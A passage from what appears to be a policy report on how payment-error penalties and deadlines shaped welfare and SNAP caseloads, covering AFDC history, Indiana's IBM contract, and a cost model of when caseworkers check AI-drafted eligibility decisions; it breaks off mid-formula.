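After adjusting for caseload growth, Dehavenon finds that the city closed 171,770 more cases in 1986 than in 1975, counting closings for every reason, and reopened 105,774 more. That is about 62 additional reopenings for every 100 additional closings. She concludes that roughly three-fifths of the people who lost aid for procedural reasons still qualified for it.

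The estimate is probably too low because it assumes that cases closed over paperwork were no more likely to reopen than other cases. It also leaves out eligible people who gave up. But some families may have been ineligible when the city closed their cases and become eligible again later. A state study that followed closed cases directly had similar results. Of the cases New York City had closed for procedural reasons, 58 percent were open again within two months and 71 percent within six.

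Dehavenon also surveyed families who had gone to charities for emergency food. Among those who had lost their cash aid, 53 percent had gone without it for more than a month. These families were worse off than most recipients, so the figure shows how bad churning could get, not what was typical. The most common reason they gave for losing aid was a missed renewal appointment, often because the letter never came.

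She attributes all this to the federal error penalty, but the timing casts doubt on that. More than four-fifths of the increase in procedural closings had happened by 1977, during years when New York City was close to bankruptcy and paid part of the cost of welfare itself. Also, more than half of the procedural closings in 1986 were in Home Relief, which the city and state funded without federal money. The federal penalty didn't apply to that program, although strict habits from AFDC may have spread to it.

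A comparison with Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal program for people who are elderly, blind or disabled, gives clearer evidence of the penalty's effect. SSI had no penalties for states, and from 1981 to 1984 AFDC applicants were 15 times as likely as SSI applicants to be refused on procedural grounds, according to research that Dehavenon cites. But SSI recipients' incomes and households also change less often than those of young families, so the penalty can't explain the whole difference.

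Brodkin and Lipsky (1983), in *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy*, report that hearing officers in Boston reversed 80 percent of the procedural refusals that people appealed in 1980. People with strong cases were presumably more likely to appeal.

Yet there is no sign that quality control drove eligible families out of AFDC overall. Simon cites estimates that no more than half of eligible families in New York City received it around 1960, while national estimates for the mid-1970s range from 74 to 87 percent. He attributes the increase to legal aid, community groups and fading stigma, which brought more people into the program even as offices made it harder to stay in.

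### What happened to the caseloads

In *Corrective Action and AFDC Dynamics*, Jordan, Matthews and colleagues (1981) made the most thorough attempt to measure the effect on caseloads. They studied six places that had cut their error rates and modeled each one's caseload using monthly records of applications, refusals and closings, along with data on jobs, wages and benefit levels. They then reran each model without the measures officials had introduced to reduce errors, such as stricter proof of eligibility and monthly income reports. The table shows how much larger each caseload would have been.

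| Place | End of study period | Additional cases without the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alameda County, California | December 1979 | 1 percent |
| San Diego County, California | June 1979 | 7 percent |
| Los Angeles County, California | September 1979 | 15 percent |
| New York State outside New York City | December 1978 | 16 percent |
| New York City | December 1978 | 31 percent |

The model for the sixth place, Florida, gave 52 percent, but its data were poor and the researchers did not trust the result.

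The main measure in Alameda County was a monthly form on which recipients had to report their income. At the end of 1974, the form was keeping the caseload almost 9 percent smaller, but five years later the effect had fallen to 1 percent. Many of the families whose cases closed came back within a month or two.

Jordan and colleagues attribute New York City's much larger effect partly to its financial crisis. All the places faced possible federal penalties, but New York City also urgently needed to spend less of its own money. SNAP could see a similar effect, because many states will also save their own money by shrinking their caseloads once cost sharing begins.

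The study can't show how many of the missing families were ineligible, because the caseload shrinks by one whether the family removed had a hidden income or had lost a form. The researchers thought New York City had kept out ineligible people and, most likely, some who were marginally eligible.

### How much of the improvement was real

A 1977 study of 15 states by the accounting firm Touche Ross found that home visits, bank checks, local case reviews and smaller caseloads seemed to reduce errors, while training programs did not. The firm estimated that quality control saved about $80 million more than it added in administrative costs between April 1973 and June 1976. But only nine of the 15 states saved more than they spent on it, and the net savings were small compared with the $7 billion to $10 billion a year that Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was costing.

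Much of the rest of the fall in errors came from simpler rules. AFDC grants once depended on a family's particular needs. A mother without a washing machine might get extra money for laundry, and a diabetic might get extra for food. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, most states replaced many of these extras with a standard amount based on family size. This left caseworkers with fewer decisions to get wrong, but it left people like the diabetic worse off. Simon cites an estimate that the shift to simpler and stricter rules explains a third of the fall in the share of AFDC cases with errors, from 41 percent in 1973 to 25 percent in 1976.

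Simplifying the rules was the only kind of reform that Piliavin, Masters and Corbett (1979), in *Administration and Organizational Influences on AFDC Case Decision Errors*, called a clear success. They found no definitive evidence that most of the others had worked. But they point out that errors fell sharply in some states that had not simplified their rules, so better work by caseworkers probably helped too.

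The national rate of AFDC overpayments fell from 11.2 to 8.7 percent between 1975 and 1977, but part of this improvement may not have been real. A Harvard dissertation by G. Mills attributes half of the decline to reviewers having more cases, spending less time on each, and finding fewer errors. A state could thus lower its official error rate by giving its reviewers more cases.

In 1978, the government decided to count paper errors, which made later error rates look worse. Including them raised the fiscal 1981 rate from 6.5 to 7.6 percent, and nine more states faced penalties as a result.

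Researchers also disagreed about whether states had traded one kind of error for another. Mills found a "fairly severe tradeoff" between reducing overpayments and reducing underpayments. Piliavin and colleagues describe a study of local agencies in which Baker found that overpayments and underpayments usually rose and fell together. Baker concluded that errors came more from inefficiency than from bias against recipients. If so, a better-run office could make fewer errors of both kinds. Neither finding covers people who received nothing, and the only evidence about them was the brief file review.

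### When the measure itself suffers

GAO had worried early on that penalties would ruin the information states needed to improve. *Better Management Information Can Be Obtained From the Quality Control System* (1980) argued that quality control should find as many errors as possible, because managers can't fix problems that nobody has reported. But a state that pays for each error it finds has a reason to find fewer. GAO also found that some reviewers checked a family's circumstances extensively while others mostly took the recipient's word, so the error rates that determined the penalties were not really comparable. It recommended that the government stop basing penalties on these rates and help states reduce errors instead.

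GAO was not consistent about this. The earlier summary had concluded that some financial incentive was probably necessary, and the 1986 report listed the loss of a possibly important enforcement tool among the drawbacks of ending penalties. Both concerns are reasonable, because an office may ignore the errors it finds if it faces no consequences, but may stop looking for errors if the consequences are heavy.

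Small samples increase the temptation to cheat. Under the standard rules of the 1980s, a state reviewed between about 300 and 2,400 cases a year in each program. In 1982, one error in one case raised New Mexico's measured Medicaid error rate from 1.8 to 10.8 percent. Federal officials tried to guard against cheating by checking every case that a state dropped from its sample and rechecking some of the others. But if a reviewer never asks the question that would reveal an error, the file may contain no sign of it.

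SNAP had a scandal of this kind in the 2010s. USDA was paying bonuses to states with low or improving error rates, and several states hired a consultant, Julie Osnes, to help lower theirs. The Justice Department alleged that her firm's advice had biased the states' reviews and led them to report false results. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle the claims. Other states and the consultant settled later.

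The problem was widespread enough that USDA did not publish a national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. The last rate before the gap was 3.66 percent, and the rate for fiscal 2017 was 6.30 percent. States may have made more errors in 2017, but much of the increase probably came from more honest reviews. If so, the official rates in the early 2010s understated SNAP's errors.

States now have far more to gain from lenient reviews, because getting below a threshold can save them $100 million a year. Their own employees still do the first round of reviews.

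### Food stamps and the three-month renewal

In the 1990s, food stamp agencies lowered their error rates honestly by shortening certification periods, the time for which a state approves a household's benefits before the household must prove again that it is eligible. Shorter periods let agencies learn sooner when a household's income had changed. They also required households to attend more interviews and find more documents, which the USDA Economic Research Service notes may discourage some eligible people from taking part.

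States used short certification periods mainly for people with jobs, whose pay often varies. In 2001, working households made up 27 percent of the food stamp caseload but received 53 percent of overpaid dollars. The share of these households certified for three months or less rose from 26 percent in 1997 to 37 percent in 2000, according to Abt Associates' *Food Stamp Certification Periods and Payment Accuracy*, a report for USDA.

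The report summarizes a study by Kabbani and Wilde (2003), who used quality control data from 1990 to 2000. They estimated that when the share of cases with short periods rose by 10 percentage points, a state's payment error rate fell by about 0.8 points, from an average of 13.1 percent. The number of working households on food stamps also fell, by 2.6 percent. Kornfeld (2002), using slightly different years and types of household, found declines of 2.3 and 2.4 percent.

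Today, a fall of 0.8 points would take a state like Arizona almost to a lower cost-sharing band. The estimate may not apply now, since the study covers a period when even a $5 mistake counted as an error. But a state looking for a quick way to reach the next threshold would find this method and its downsides in the research literature.

Shorter periods worked as intended if the households that left were no longer eligible. Homonoff and Somerville's *Program Recertification Costs* (2021) tests whether people who fail to renew are ineligible. SNAP recipients who get a later date for their renewal interview have less time to rebook if they miss it. If everyone who failed to renew were ineligible, the date would make no difference. But later dates reduced successful renewals by 22 percent. Most of the households that lost benefits this way were soon back on SNAP, though a quarter stayed off.

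In South Carolina, people mainly left food stamps when their renewals were due, and more frequent renewals made them leave sooner, according to research that Ribar and Edelhoch summarize. Some of them had no doubt found better-paid work, but this pattern and the evidence on interview dates make it hard to believe that most of the effect of frequent renewals came from removing ineligible people.

In national figures from the same period, errors moved in opposite directions. The third column in this table is the share of refusals and terminations that reviewers judged wrong, and the last is the total USDA charged states for high payment error rates, before negotiations.

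| Fiscal year | Payment error rate | Wrong refusals and terminations | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10.7 percent | 2.4 percent | $27 million |
| 1999 | 9.9 percent | 2.6 percent | $31 million |
| 2000 | 8.9 percent | 3.6 percent | $46 million |
| 2001 | 8.7 percent | 5.5 percent | $134 million |

Over three years, payment errors fell by about a fifth, while wrong refusals more than doubled as a share of all refusals. Some of the drop in payment errors is artificial, because in 2000 USDA stopped counting errors of less than $25 for eligible households. This did not affect the refusal figures. California accounted for $114 million of the penalties in 2001, so the last column overstates how much pressure grew in other states.

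USDA did offer states some reward for getting refusals right. A state with a payment error rate below 6 percent could get extra administrative money, but only if its rate of wrong refusals was below the national average. Ten states qualified in 2001. A state with a payment error rate of 9 percent could not get the bonus, however carefully it handled refusals, and had good reason to worry about the penalty. Abt Associates does not show that the penalty caused the rise in wrong refusals, and three years of national averages can't prove it, but they are what one would expect if offices focused on the errors with the most money at stake.

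### The 2025 law and the falling caseload

The number of households receiving SNAP fell by 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, even though unemployment rose slightly. It fell in every state except Alaska, and by half in Arizona. The law that created cost sharing took effect in July 2025, and people disagree about how much of the decline it explains.

Rosenbaum and colleagues at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, whom Corinth quotes, argue that the expense and urgency of cost sharing may push states to delay or wrongly deny benefits, and that this is probably already affecting the number of people on SNAP. The history of AFDC makes that plausible, because states then also faced a large bill for overpayments and none for wrongful denials, and many responded by demanding more paperwork.

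Analysts at the American Enterprise Institute are more skeptical. Rachidi argues that some of the decline was to be expected, since the caseload was already falling before the law passed. The law also made many people ineligible, or likely to become so, by extending work requirements to adults up to age 64 and to parents of older children, and by ending eligibility for some refugees and asylum seekers. When people lose benefits under these rules, error penalties are not the cause.

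Corinth agrees that the caseload fell faster from October 2025 than its earlier trend would suggest. Fiscal 2026 began that month, and errors from that fiscal year count toward states' first two bills, so cost sharing may have caused the faster decline. But states were carrying out the law's other changes at about the same time, and those could also explain it.

To separate these causes, Corinth used the law's special rules for its first few years, which give some states much more reason than others to reduce their error rates. One of these rules exempts states with error rates above 13.33 percent. If cost sharing had caused the decline, one might expect caseloads to have fallen further in the states with more at stake. Corinth compared caseload changes after the law passed and found no significant relationship between how much a state had at stake and how its caseload changed.

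Corinth's result is a good reason not to generalize from the two most striking states, which on their own would have suggested a different conclusion. Arizona, which had a threshold within reach, lost half its caseload. Alaska qualified for the exemption and its caseload did not fall, but the state was also under a court order to process applications on time, which may have added people to the rolls.

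His comparison can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere. Suppose fear of cost sharing led every state to demand more documents, and this cut every caseload by 5 percent. The difference between the groups would be zero, just as it would if cost sharing had no effect. Corinth says his study does not measure any nationwide effect.

The comparison works best if state officials know which group they are in and act accordingly, but they may all respond the same way. AFDC agencies spent years trying to avoid penalties that the government hardly ever collected, which suggests that they reacted more to the threat than to a careful estimate of what they would owe. A SNAP director who reads that error rates could cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars may tighten the rules without checking whether the state is exempt until 2030.

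Total caseloads are also a crude measure of wrongful denials. Households that are easy to verify lower a state's error rate, so a state could turn away more eligible people with irregular work while enrolling more retirees, and its caseload might barely change.

Error penalties have led offices to make fewer wrong payments, though the official rates exaggerated the improvement, sometimes badly. The penalties have also led offices to demand more proof and renew cases more often, and both changes have caused eligible people to lose benefits. Nobody knows whether the total number of mistakes rose or fell, because nobody has investigated refusals as thoroughly as payments. A lower payment error rate is therefore weak evidence that an office has become more accurate, whether or not it uses AI.

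Better evidence on the current decline should be available, because states record why they close each case and whether the household comes back. If cost sharing is pushing out eligible people, procedural closings should be rising faster than findings of ineligibility, and many of those households should be back within two months, as they were in New York City. If new work requirements are the main cause, most of the households should not return.

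## What caseworkers did when delay was penalized

When the government penalized payment errors, welfare offices demanded more paperwork and closed more cases. A penalty for delay can also lead to refusals, because an office with little time to chase a missing document can quickly refuse someone for not providing it. In Indiana in the late 2000s, call-center workers who had fallen behind reportedly refused people to make their work look timely.

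### Indiana's contract with IBM

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to change how people applied for food stamps, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the cash program that replaced AFDC. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the existing system the worst in America, citing fraud, high error rates and poor service. Analysts had found that applicants made more than two million unnecessary trips a year to welfare offices.

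Under the new system, people applied online or by phone. About 1,500 state employees moved to IBM's subcontractors, though the state kept the final decision on eligibility. The system stored scanned documents and put tasks in a queue, but did not use AI in today's sense. Each family used to have its own caseworker, but now the next free worker took the next task, and callers reached a different person each time. IBM switched over 12 counties in October 2007, 27 in March 2008 and 20 that May, but never switched over the other 33.

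The contract promised decisions that were "efficient, accurate and timely," but its penalties for missing these goals took effect at different times. The table draws on the Indiana Court of Appeals' *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2014) and the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016).

| What the contract penalized | Cost to IBM | When it applied |
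|---|---|---|
| Missing a major milestone in the rollout | $150,000 to $350,000 | During the rollout |
| Missing service targets, such as deadlines for applications | $500 to $5,000 | Some from September 2008 |
| Processing errors | Penalties, with incentives for doing well | Only once all 92 counties had switched |
| Federal penalties against the state | Half the penalty | Only once all 92 counties had switched |

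In *Automating Inequality*, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks writes that response time in the call centers was a key performance indicator, while the accuracy of decisions was not. IBM paid small penalties for lateness. The contract also had separate accuracy measures, stricter than those the state was already using, but they never took effect, so IBM paid nothing under them for wrongful denials.

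### Refused for "failure to cooperate"

In June 2007, before the first counties switched, the head of the state agency complained to IBM of "tens of thousands of calls unanswered." *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that about 11,000 documents were waiting for processing that December, and that nearly 283,000 were missing by early 2009. The state also complained that staff had filed scanned documents under the wrong category. Yet a trial judge later found that IBM had consistently met its targets for scanning and indexing documents. It kept missing its targets for deciding applications on time.

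Staff could refuse an applicant over one missing document. They often assumed that the applicant was at fault and recorded a "failure to cooperate," and the letter did not identify what was missing. In 2008, Omega Young missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in the hospital with ovarian cancer. She called to explain, but the state cut her off for failure to cooperate, NPR reports. *caseworkers vs computers* (Eubanks, 2013) describes a nun who lost her benefits the same way after repeatedly trying to move a phone interview that clashed with playing the church organ.

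Eubanks counts more than 700,000 people whom Indiana denied help in the first three years. That total doesn't show how many were eligible, since any welfare office turns down many ineligible people. Eubanks also reports that call-center workers were sometimes so far behind that they recommended denying applications early to make their performance look timely, then told applicants to reapply or appeal. Wu and Meyer repeat this account but cite only Eubanks, and neither source estimates how often it happened.

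In 2012, the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the state's refusal letters were unconstitutional because they left applicants to work out the reason from a list of possibilities. But the court also held that federal law lets a state refuse food stamps to someone who fails to cooperate, according to Case Clips' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), a summary from the state courts. The state could therefore still refuse people quickly, as long as its letters explained why. Sheila Perdue, a deaf woman who had been unable to complete a phone interview, won a right to reasonable accommodation, though not necessarily to a caseworker.

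### Ten years in court

Federal Medicaid officials intervened in July 2009. They found that Indiana consistently failed to meet federal processing requirements, citing long waits and people wrongly losing coverage. IBM had agreed to a corrective action plan that month. By September it had added staff and improved its technology, but decisions were no faster.

Daniels canceled the contract in October 2009, saying that IBM had tried hard but the concept was flawed. Indiana moved to a hybrid system, which kept much of IBM's technology but returned decisions to local offices, where applicants could meet staff. The state also kept ACS, a subcontractor that welfare advocates blamed for many of the problems, and gave it an eight-year, $638 million contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011). A judge later issued a preliminary injunction requiring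 the state to meet food stamp deadlines, the Indianapolis Business Journal reports.

Indiana and IBM sued each other in May 2010. The state estimated that at least 80,000 of a million applications had been late during the 12 months measured. In 2012, the trial judge ruled for IBM. He reasoned that IBM had paid the agreed charges for lateness and that paying them was an alternative to meeting the targets. The state had described these charges as tiny.

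In 2016, the Indiana Supreme Court rejected this reading, under which IBM could pay the charge and miss a target whenever speeding up would cost more than $5,000. The court disagreed because, under the contract, the charges did not limit the state's right to terminate it. IBM's repeated failures together justified ending the contract. IBM therefore risked losing a $1.3 billion contract as well as paying a few thousand dollars per missed target.

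The trial court then awarded the state $128 million, less $49.5 million that Indiana owed IBM, mostly for subcontracts the state took over from IBM, which left about $78 million (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019). The justices upheld the award in 2019, almost a decade after the contract ended, so managers in 2008 could hardly have planned around the amount.

### The fall in enrollment

Because the rollout stopped partway, Wu and Meyer could compare counties that switched with counties that did not. They linked welfare records on nearly three million people to tax data and estimated

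log(y) = county effect + month effect + δD + βX + error

Here y is the number of people on a program in a given county and month. D is 1 once the county has switched and 0 before, and X covers changes in population. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as their usual poverty, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected the whole state at once, such as the recession. δ is how much enrollment then changed in counties that switched compared with those that did not.

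| Program | Usual time between renewals | Enrollment after one year | Average effect over three years | Extra recipients leaving each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | Down 24 percent | Down 19.0 percent | 1.05 per 100 |
| Food stamps | 6 to 12 months | Down 15 percent | Down 10.1 percent | 0.74 per 100 |
| Medicaid | 12 months | Down 4 percent | Down 2.8 percent | 0.04 per 100, not distinguishable from zero |

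The losses were largest in TANF, the program with the most frequent renewals. TANF families are also poorer on average, so they might have coped less well with the new system. To test this, Wu and Meyer looked at people who were receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over three years, these people's TANF enrollment fell by 11.5 percent and their food stamp enrollment by 4.2 percent, while their Medicaid enrollment hardly changed. Such differences within the same group suggest that the renewal process caused the losses.

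The comparison is persuasive for food stamps. Enrollment in the two groups of counties had moved together for years, and adding counties across the state line to the comparison gave similar results. The Medicaid estimate is weaker. IBM switched counties in large regional groups, and once Wu and Meyer account for that, the short-run effect could be due to chance.

Wu and Meyer also found that people who left food stamps in the switched counties had earned 7.9 percent less before the rollout than people who left elsewhere, and were more likely to have a disability in the household. New recipients in these counties were also poorer than new recipients elsewhere. The system therefore removed needier people at renewal, but seems to have deterred better-off people from applying. This may explain why *Program Recertification Costs*, which studied only renewals, found that the process pushed out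 needy people, while a well-known study of new applicants found the reverse.

Bhardwaj and Tabak, in *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime*, used the same staged rollout to study the wider effects of losing benefits. They found that the rollout increased bankruptcy filings and the number of debts in collection.

Yet Indiana's payments seem to have become more accurate. In quality control data, the share of food stamp cases with an overpayment fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. Wu and Meyer infer that some of the people the system kept out were ineligible. The data cover the whole state, so they can't show whether the improvement came from the counties that switched. The data also leave out wrongful denials.

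### Deadlines or automation?

In her account of early refusals, Eubanks links some of the harm to time targets, but the dates suggest that the contract's charges for lateness did not start the decline in food stamp enrollment. Those charges took effect in the switched counties in September 2008 at the earliest. By about April 2008, six months after the first 12 counties switched, the share of their residents on food stamps had already fallen by 10 percent.

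Federal deadlines can't explain the gap either, since they applied in every county. IBM also helped process applications in the counties that had not switched, under separate performance measures. Wu and Meyer's estimates therefore reflect the effect of the new system more than that of deadlines or hiring a contractor. Deadlines may have made things worse once the backlog existed.

It is harder to say which part of the new system did the damage, because families lost their caseworkers at the same time as call centers jammed, documents disappeared, and recipients had to resubmit papers the state already had. When it announced the cancellation, the state blamed the loss of face-to-face meetings and the division of cases into tasks. IBM made much the same argument in court, which helped its case because the state had chosen the design. Food stamp enrollment began to recover around the time the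 contract was revised, but several things changed at once then too.

USDA sees advantages and drawbacks in both shared task queues and assigned caseworkers. USDA's *Strategies for Balancing Accuracy and Timeliness* (2025) explains that a queue keeps cases from waiting for one particular worker, but each worker may see only part of a case and miss something. An assigned caseworker sees the whole case, but the work is harder to reassign when that person is away. One state uses a queue for most applicants and assigned caseworkers for people who are elderly or disabled, according to USDA's *SNAP Application Processing Timeliness* (2026). Omega Young and Sheila Perdue might both have kept their benefits under that arrangement.

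The largest charges in force during the rollout were for missing its milestones, and they may have mattered more than the charges for late decisions. A penalty for launching late gives a contractor a reason to launch before the system works. Indiana approved expansions in March and May 2008 even though calls were going unanswered and applications were being processed late in the first counties. But the state also had its own reasons to continue, and its officials were publicly praising the project that year.

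### Quotas and rankings

In 2007, the Social Security Administration asked its disability judges to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. The judges' union sued, arguing that the goal pushed judges to approve claims, because a refusal takes longer to write and the claimant can appeal it. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, so the argument never went to trial. The judges' approval rates fell sharply after about 2009, while the goal was still in place. The goal may still have led to some hasty approvals, but other pressures must have outweighed it.

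Patent examiners provide a better test, though they judge inventions rather than people. The US patent office expects examiners to spend less time on each application after a promotion. Granting an application is quicker than rejecting it, because an examiner has to find a reason to reject. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents, and the additional patents appeared to be invalid.

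In Indiana, by contrast, refusing an application was quicker than approving it, because a worker could close it over one missing document but had to check everything before approving it. Time pressure seems to favor whichever answer takes less work, and the agency's rules determine which one that is. To predict the effect of a deadline, an agency could start by timing an approval and a refusal.

In 2013, under pressure over its backlog, the Department of Veterans Affairs set out to decide every disability claim more than two years old within 60 days, and it let staff issue provisional decisions on the evidence they had. *Review of VBA's Special Initiative To Process Rating Claims Pending Over 2 Years*, by the department's inspector general (2014), found mistakes in nearly a third of the decisions sampled. The department had also stopped counting claims with provisional decisions as pending,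 even when they needed more work, so the backlog looked smaller than it was. The mistakes can't all be blamed on the deadline, because old claims tend to be complicated and the review had no comparison group.

Florida ranked its welfare regions against one another on measures such as how many TANF clients found work. Caseworkers could sanction clients who broke the program's rules by stopping the whole family's grant. Soss, Fording and Schram (2011), in *The Organization of Discipline*, combined state records with fieldwork and found that regions tended to sanction more clients after receiving poor performance results. The rankings put pressure on regions to produce results rather than to decide faster, but this pressure worked in a similar way. A client who isn't working or looking for work lowers a region's scores, and closing the case removes that client from the count.

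The finding concerns how often caseworkers used sanctions, not how often the sanctions were justified, which related research suggests would be hard to judge. *From Work Support to Work Motivator* (Houser, Schram and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 143 Florida caseworkers and found wide disagreement over whether a lack of child care excused a parent from the work rules. Caseworkers' views on this were related to their sanction decisions. Only about half of the caseworkers who received the survey replied, but the disagreement shows how much room they had to respond to pressure.

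### When a deadline saves lives

The best evidence for time targets comes from English hospitals, which had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Critics worried that doctors would rush. Many patients did leave just before the four-hour mark, which shows the target changed what hospitals did.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used this spike to estimate the target's effects. They worked out how waiting times would have been distributed without the target and how many patients hospitals had moved forward, then compared actual outcomes with those expected without the target. The target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths by about 14 percent. Hospitals also admitted more patients, which cost more, but the researchers attribute most of the benefit to faster treatment.

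Survival is a better test than an official accuracy rate, and this result challenges the assumption that deadlines lead to worse decisions. Delay also harms people who need food or medical coverage. But a hospital that sends a sick patient home just before the deadline may soon see that patient again, in worse condition, and a death is hard to overlook. A benefits office can meet its deadline by refusing an eligible person, who may then give up. Hospitals could also respond by spending more, for instance by admitting patients they were unsure about, which is not an option for an office with a fixed staff and a long queue.

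### Backlogs and outdated facts

The Food Research & Action Center (FRAC 2026), an anti-hunger group, argues that timeliness and payment accuracy "move together." If a recipient reports a raise in March and nobody enters it until June, the state overpays the household in the meantime. If the recipient reports losing a job, the same delay causes an underpayment. A reviewer who samples either case may count an error that faster processing would have prevented, even though the recipient did everything right.

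The argument holds for renewals and reported changes, where the state is already paying benefits. It is weaker for new applications, because an applicant who is still waiting can't add to the payment error rate. A state worried about that rate therefore has a reason to clear its backlog of reported changes first and let new applicants wait.

Alaska fits FRAC's argument, since it has both the country's highest payment error rate and a court order over late decisions. But a badly run office would probably be both slow and inaccurate even if neither problem caused the other. USDA's guide is more cautious than FRAC. It tells states to pursue both speed and accuracy, but warns that some ways of saving time, such as asking for less proof or approving benefits for longer periods, may affect accuracy.

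FRAC also offers staff cuts as an explanation for why Arizona's SNAP caseload fell by half. The state laid off about 160 eligibility workers in the summer of 2025, leaving 40 percent fewer than in July 2024. In December, the governor provided $7.5 million for overtime and more than 100 new workers. In Massachusetts, where caseworkers reportedly have about 1,300 cases each, the agency failed to connect 68 percent of calls to caseworkers in 2025. A caseload can shrink because nobody answers the phone, even if no manager decides to be stricter. Such a decline would look the same in total caseload figures as one caused by error penalties.

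### When speed and accuracy conflict

Suppose an office has 4,000 minutes of staff time a day and a proper decision takes 40 minutes, so it can decide 100 applications a day. If 120 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 20 a day and passes 400 after a month of working days. If the office can't hire, it can keep up by giving each application about 33 minutes, or by deciding some properly and refusing others quickly. If a quick refusal over a missing document takes 10 minutes, the office needs 27 of them a day to keep up.

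But some of the people it refuses will come back. Let m be the minutes a proper decision takes, q the minutes a quick refusal takes, and r the share of refused applicants who reapply and then get a proper decision. Each quick refusal saves

(m − q) − rm

With m = 40 and q = 10, a quick refusal saves the office 30 minutes now but adds 40r minutes of work later, on average. If 71 percent of people came back, as in New York City in the 1980s, the net saving would be less than two minutes. If more than 75 percent came back, quick refusals would create more work than they saved.

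The office's records may not show this, because a new application has a new deadline. If the office refuses a family on day 29 and approves its second application three weeks later, the approval counts as on time, even though the family has waited seven weeks and the staff have closed two cases. Waiting can also add work directly when people apply again before they have an answer to their first application. USDA reports that online forms make this easier.

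An office can improve both speed and accuracy by removing wasted work. Suppose staff spend 10 of the 40 minutes rereading a file after a second request for pay stubs. If they can confirm wages from a payroll database during the interview, as USDA suggests, a decision takes 30 minutes. The office can then decide all 120 applications properly in 3,600 minutes, with 400 left to check difficult ones. Applicants wait less, and their wage figures are less likely to be out of date.

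Speed and accuracy conflict again once the office has no more waste to remove. If applications rise to 140 a day, even 30 minutes each takes 4,200 minutes, and staff must skip steps or fall behind. The same happens if managers cut staff because the process is faster. Deadlines are therefore most likely to harm accuracy where the number of staff is fixed, the queue is full and a refusal counts as a finished case. Indiana's call centers met all three conditions, and the contract's penalties for errors had not yet begun.

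## When staff check AI output and when they stop

Indiana's call-center workers could save time by refusing people. A caseworker whose office uses AI can also save time by accepting the software's draft decision without checking it. The caseworker could instead check the draft against the file, or set it aside and do the case by hand. The agency's records may look the same whichever option the caseworker chooses, because the caseworker signs the decision every time, but the choice determines how many of the AI's errors reach applicants.

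### What a check is worth

This example uses invented figures to show how staff might choose whether to check AI output. Suppose an AI tool gets 5 percent of its drafts wrong. Checking a draft takes a caseworker 10 minutes, which costs $6.67 at $40 an hour, and catches 80 percent of errors. An uncaught error costs the decider $300 on average, through a reprimand, the work of reopening the case or a share of a penalty.

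Without a check, 5 percent of decisions are wrong and each error costs the caseworker $300, an average of $15 a case. Checking prevents 80 percent of those errors, saving $12 a case. That is more than the $6.67 a check costs, so the caseworker checks, and 1 percent of decisions are still wrong.

Suppose the queue is full and every extra minute on a case adds $1 in penalties for lateness. The check now costs $16.67 and gains $12, so the caseworker stops checking. With the same AI, 5 percent of decisions are now wrong, five times as many as with checking. A penalty of 54 cents a minute would have been enough to stop the checks.

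More generally, checking is worthwhile when

e × c × F > t × (w + k)

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors a check catches, and F is what an uncaught error costs the decider. A check takes t minutes, and each minute costs w in staff time and k in penalties for delay. In the example, the caseworker checks only if the AI's error rate is above 2.8 percent without the deadline cost, or above 6.9 percent with it.

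| AI's error rate | Gain from a check | Wrong decisions, no deadline cost | Wrong decisions, $1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $24.00 | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 percent | $12.00 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 3 percent | $7.20 | 0.6 percent | 3 percent |
| 2 percent | $4.80 | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| 1 percent | $2.40 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 0.5 percent | $1.20 | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |

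Without a deadline penalty, replacing an AI that errs in 5 percent of cases with one that errs in 2 percent doubles the number of wrong decisions, because the caseworker no longer has a reason to check. An AI that errs in 1 percent of cases also goes unchecked and leads to as many wrong decisions as the original, but it saves the office ten minutes a case. One that errs in 0.5 percent of cases leads to fewer wrong decisions than the original, even unchecked.

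The value of a check also depends on the kind of error it would catch. In a state with a 10 percent payment error rate, wrongly approving a household raises that rate nine times as much as wrongly refusing it. If the cost to the decider followed the same ratio, a wrongful refusal would cost about $33, and checking a draft refusal would gain $1.33. The caseworker would check draft approvals and sign draft refusals without checking them. Checking refusals would be worthwhile only if the AI got at least a quarter of them wrong.

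Few caseworkers make this calculation, and some would check every file out of a sense of duty. But managers who set a daily quota in effect decide how much a caseworker loses by spending a minute on checking, and they may not notice that they have made checking not worth the time. Staff also need a good idea of how often the AI is wrong. A caseworker who believes its error rate is 2 percent when it is 5 percent would stop checking even without a deadline.

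### A model with three choices

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add the option of doing the work by hand and separate the worker's interests from the institution's. The worker chooses d, the probability of giving a case to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result, from 0 to 1. The chance that the final work is right is

p = (1 − d)h + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)h

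Here h is the chance that the worker gets a case right by hand, and a is the chance that the AI does. The detection function φ(s) is the chance that a check finds an error. It is zero without any effort and rises with effort, but more and more slowly, because a quick look finds the obvious mistakes and the rest take longer. The three terms in the sum cover cases done by hand, correct AI drafts, and wrong drafts that the worker catches and redoes correctly.

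If M is the cost of doing a case by hand, V(s) is the cost of checking, and running the AI costs nothing, the worker's expected cost is

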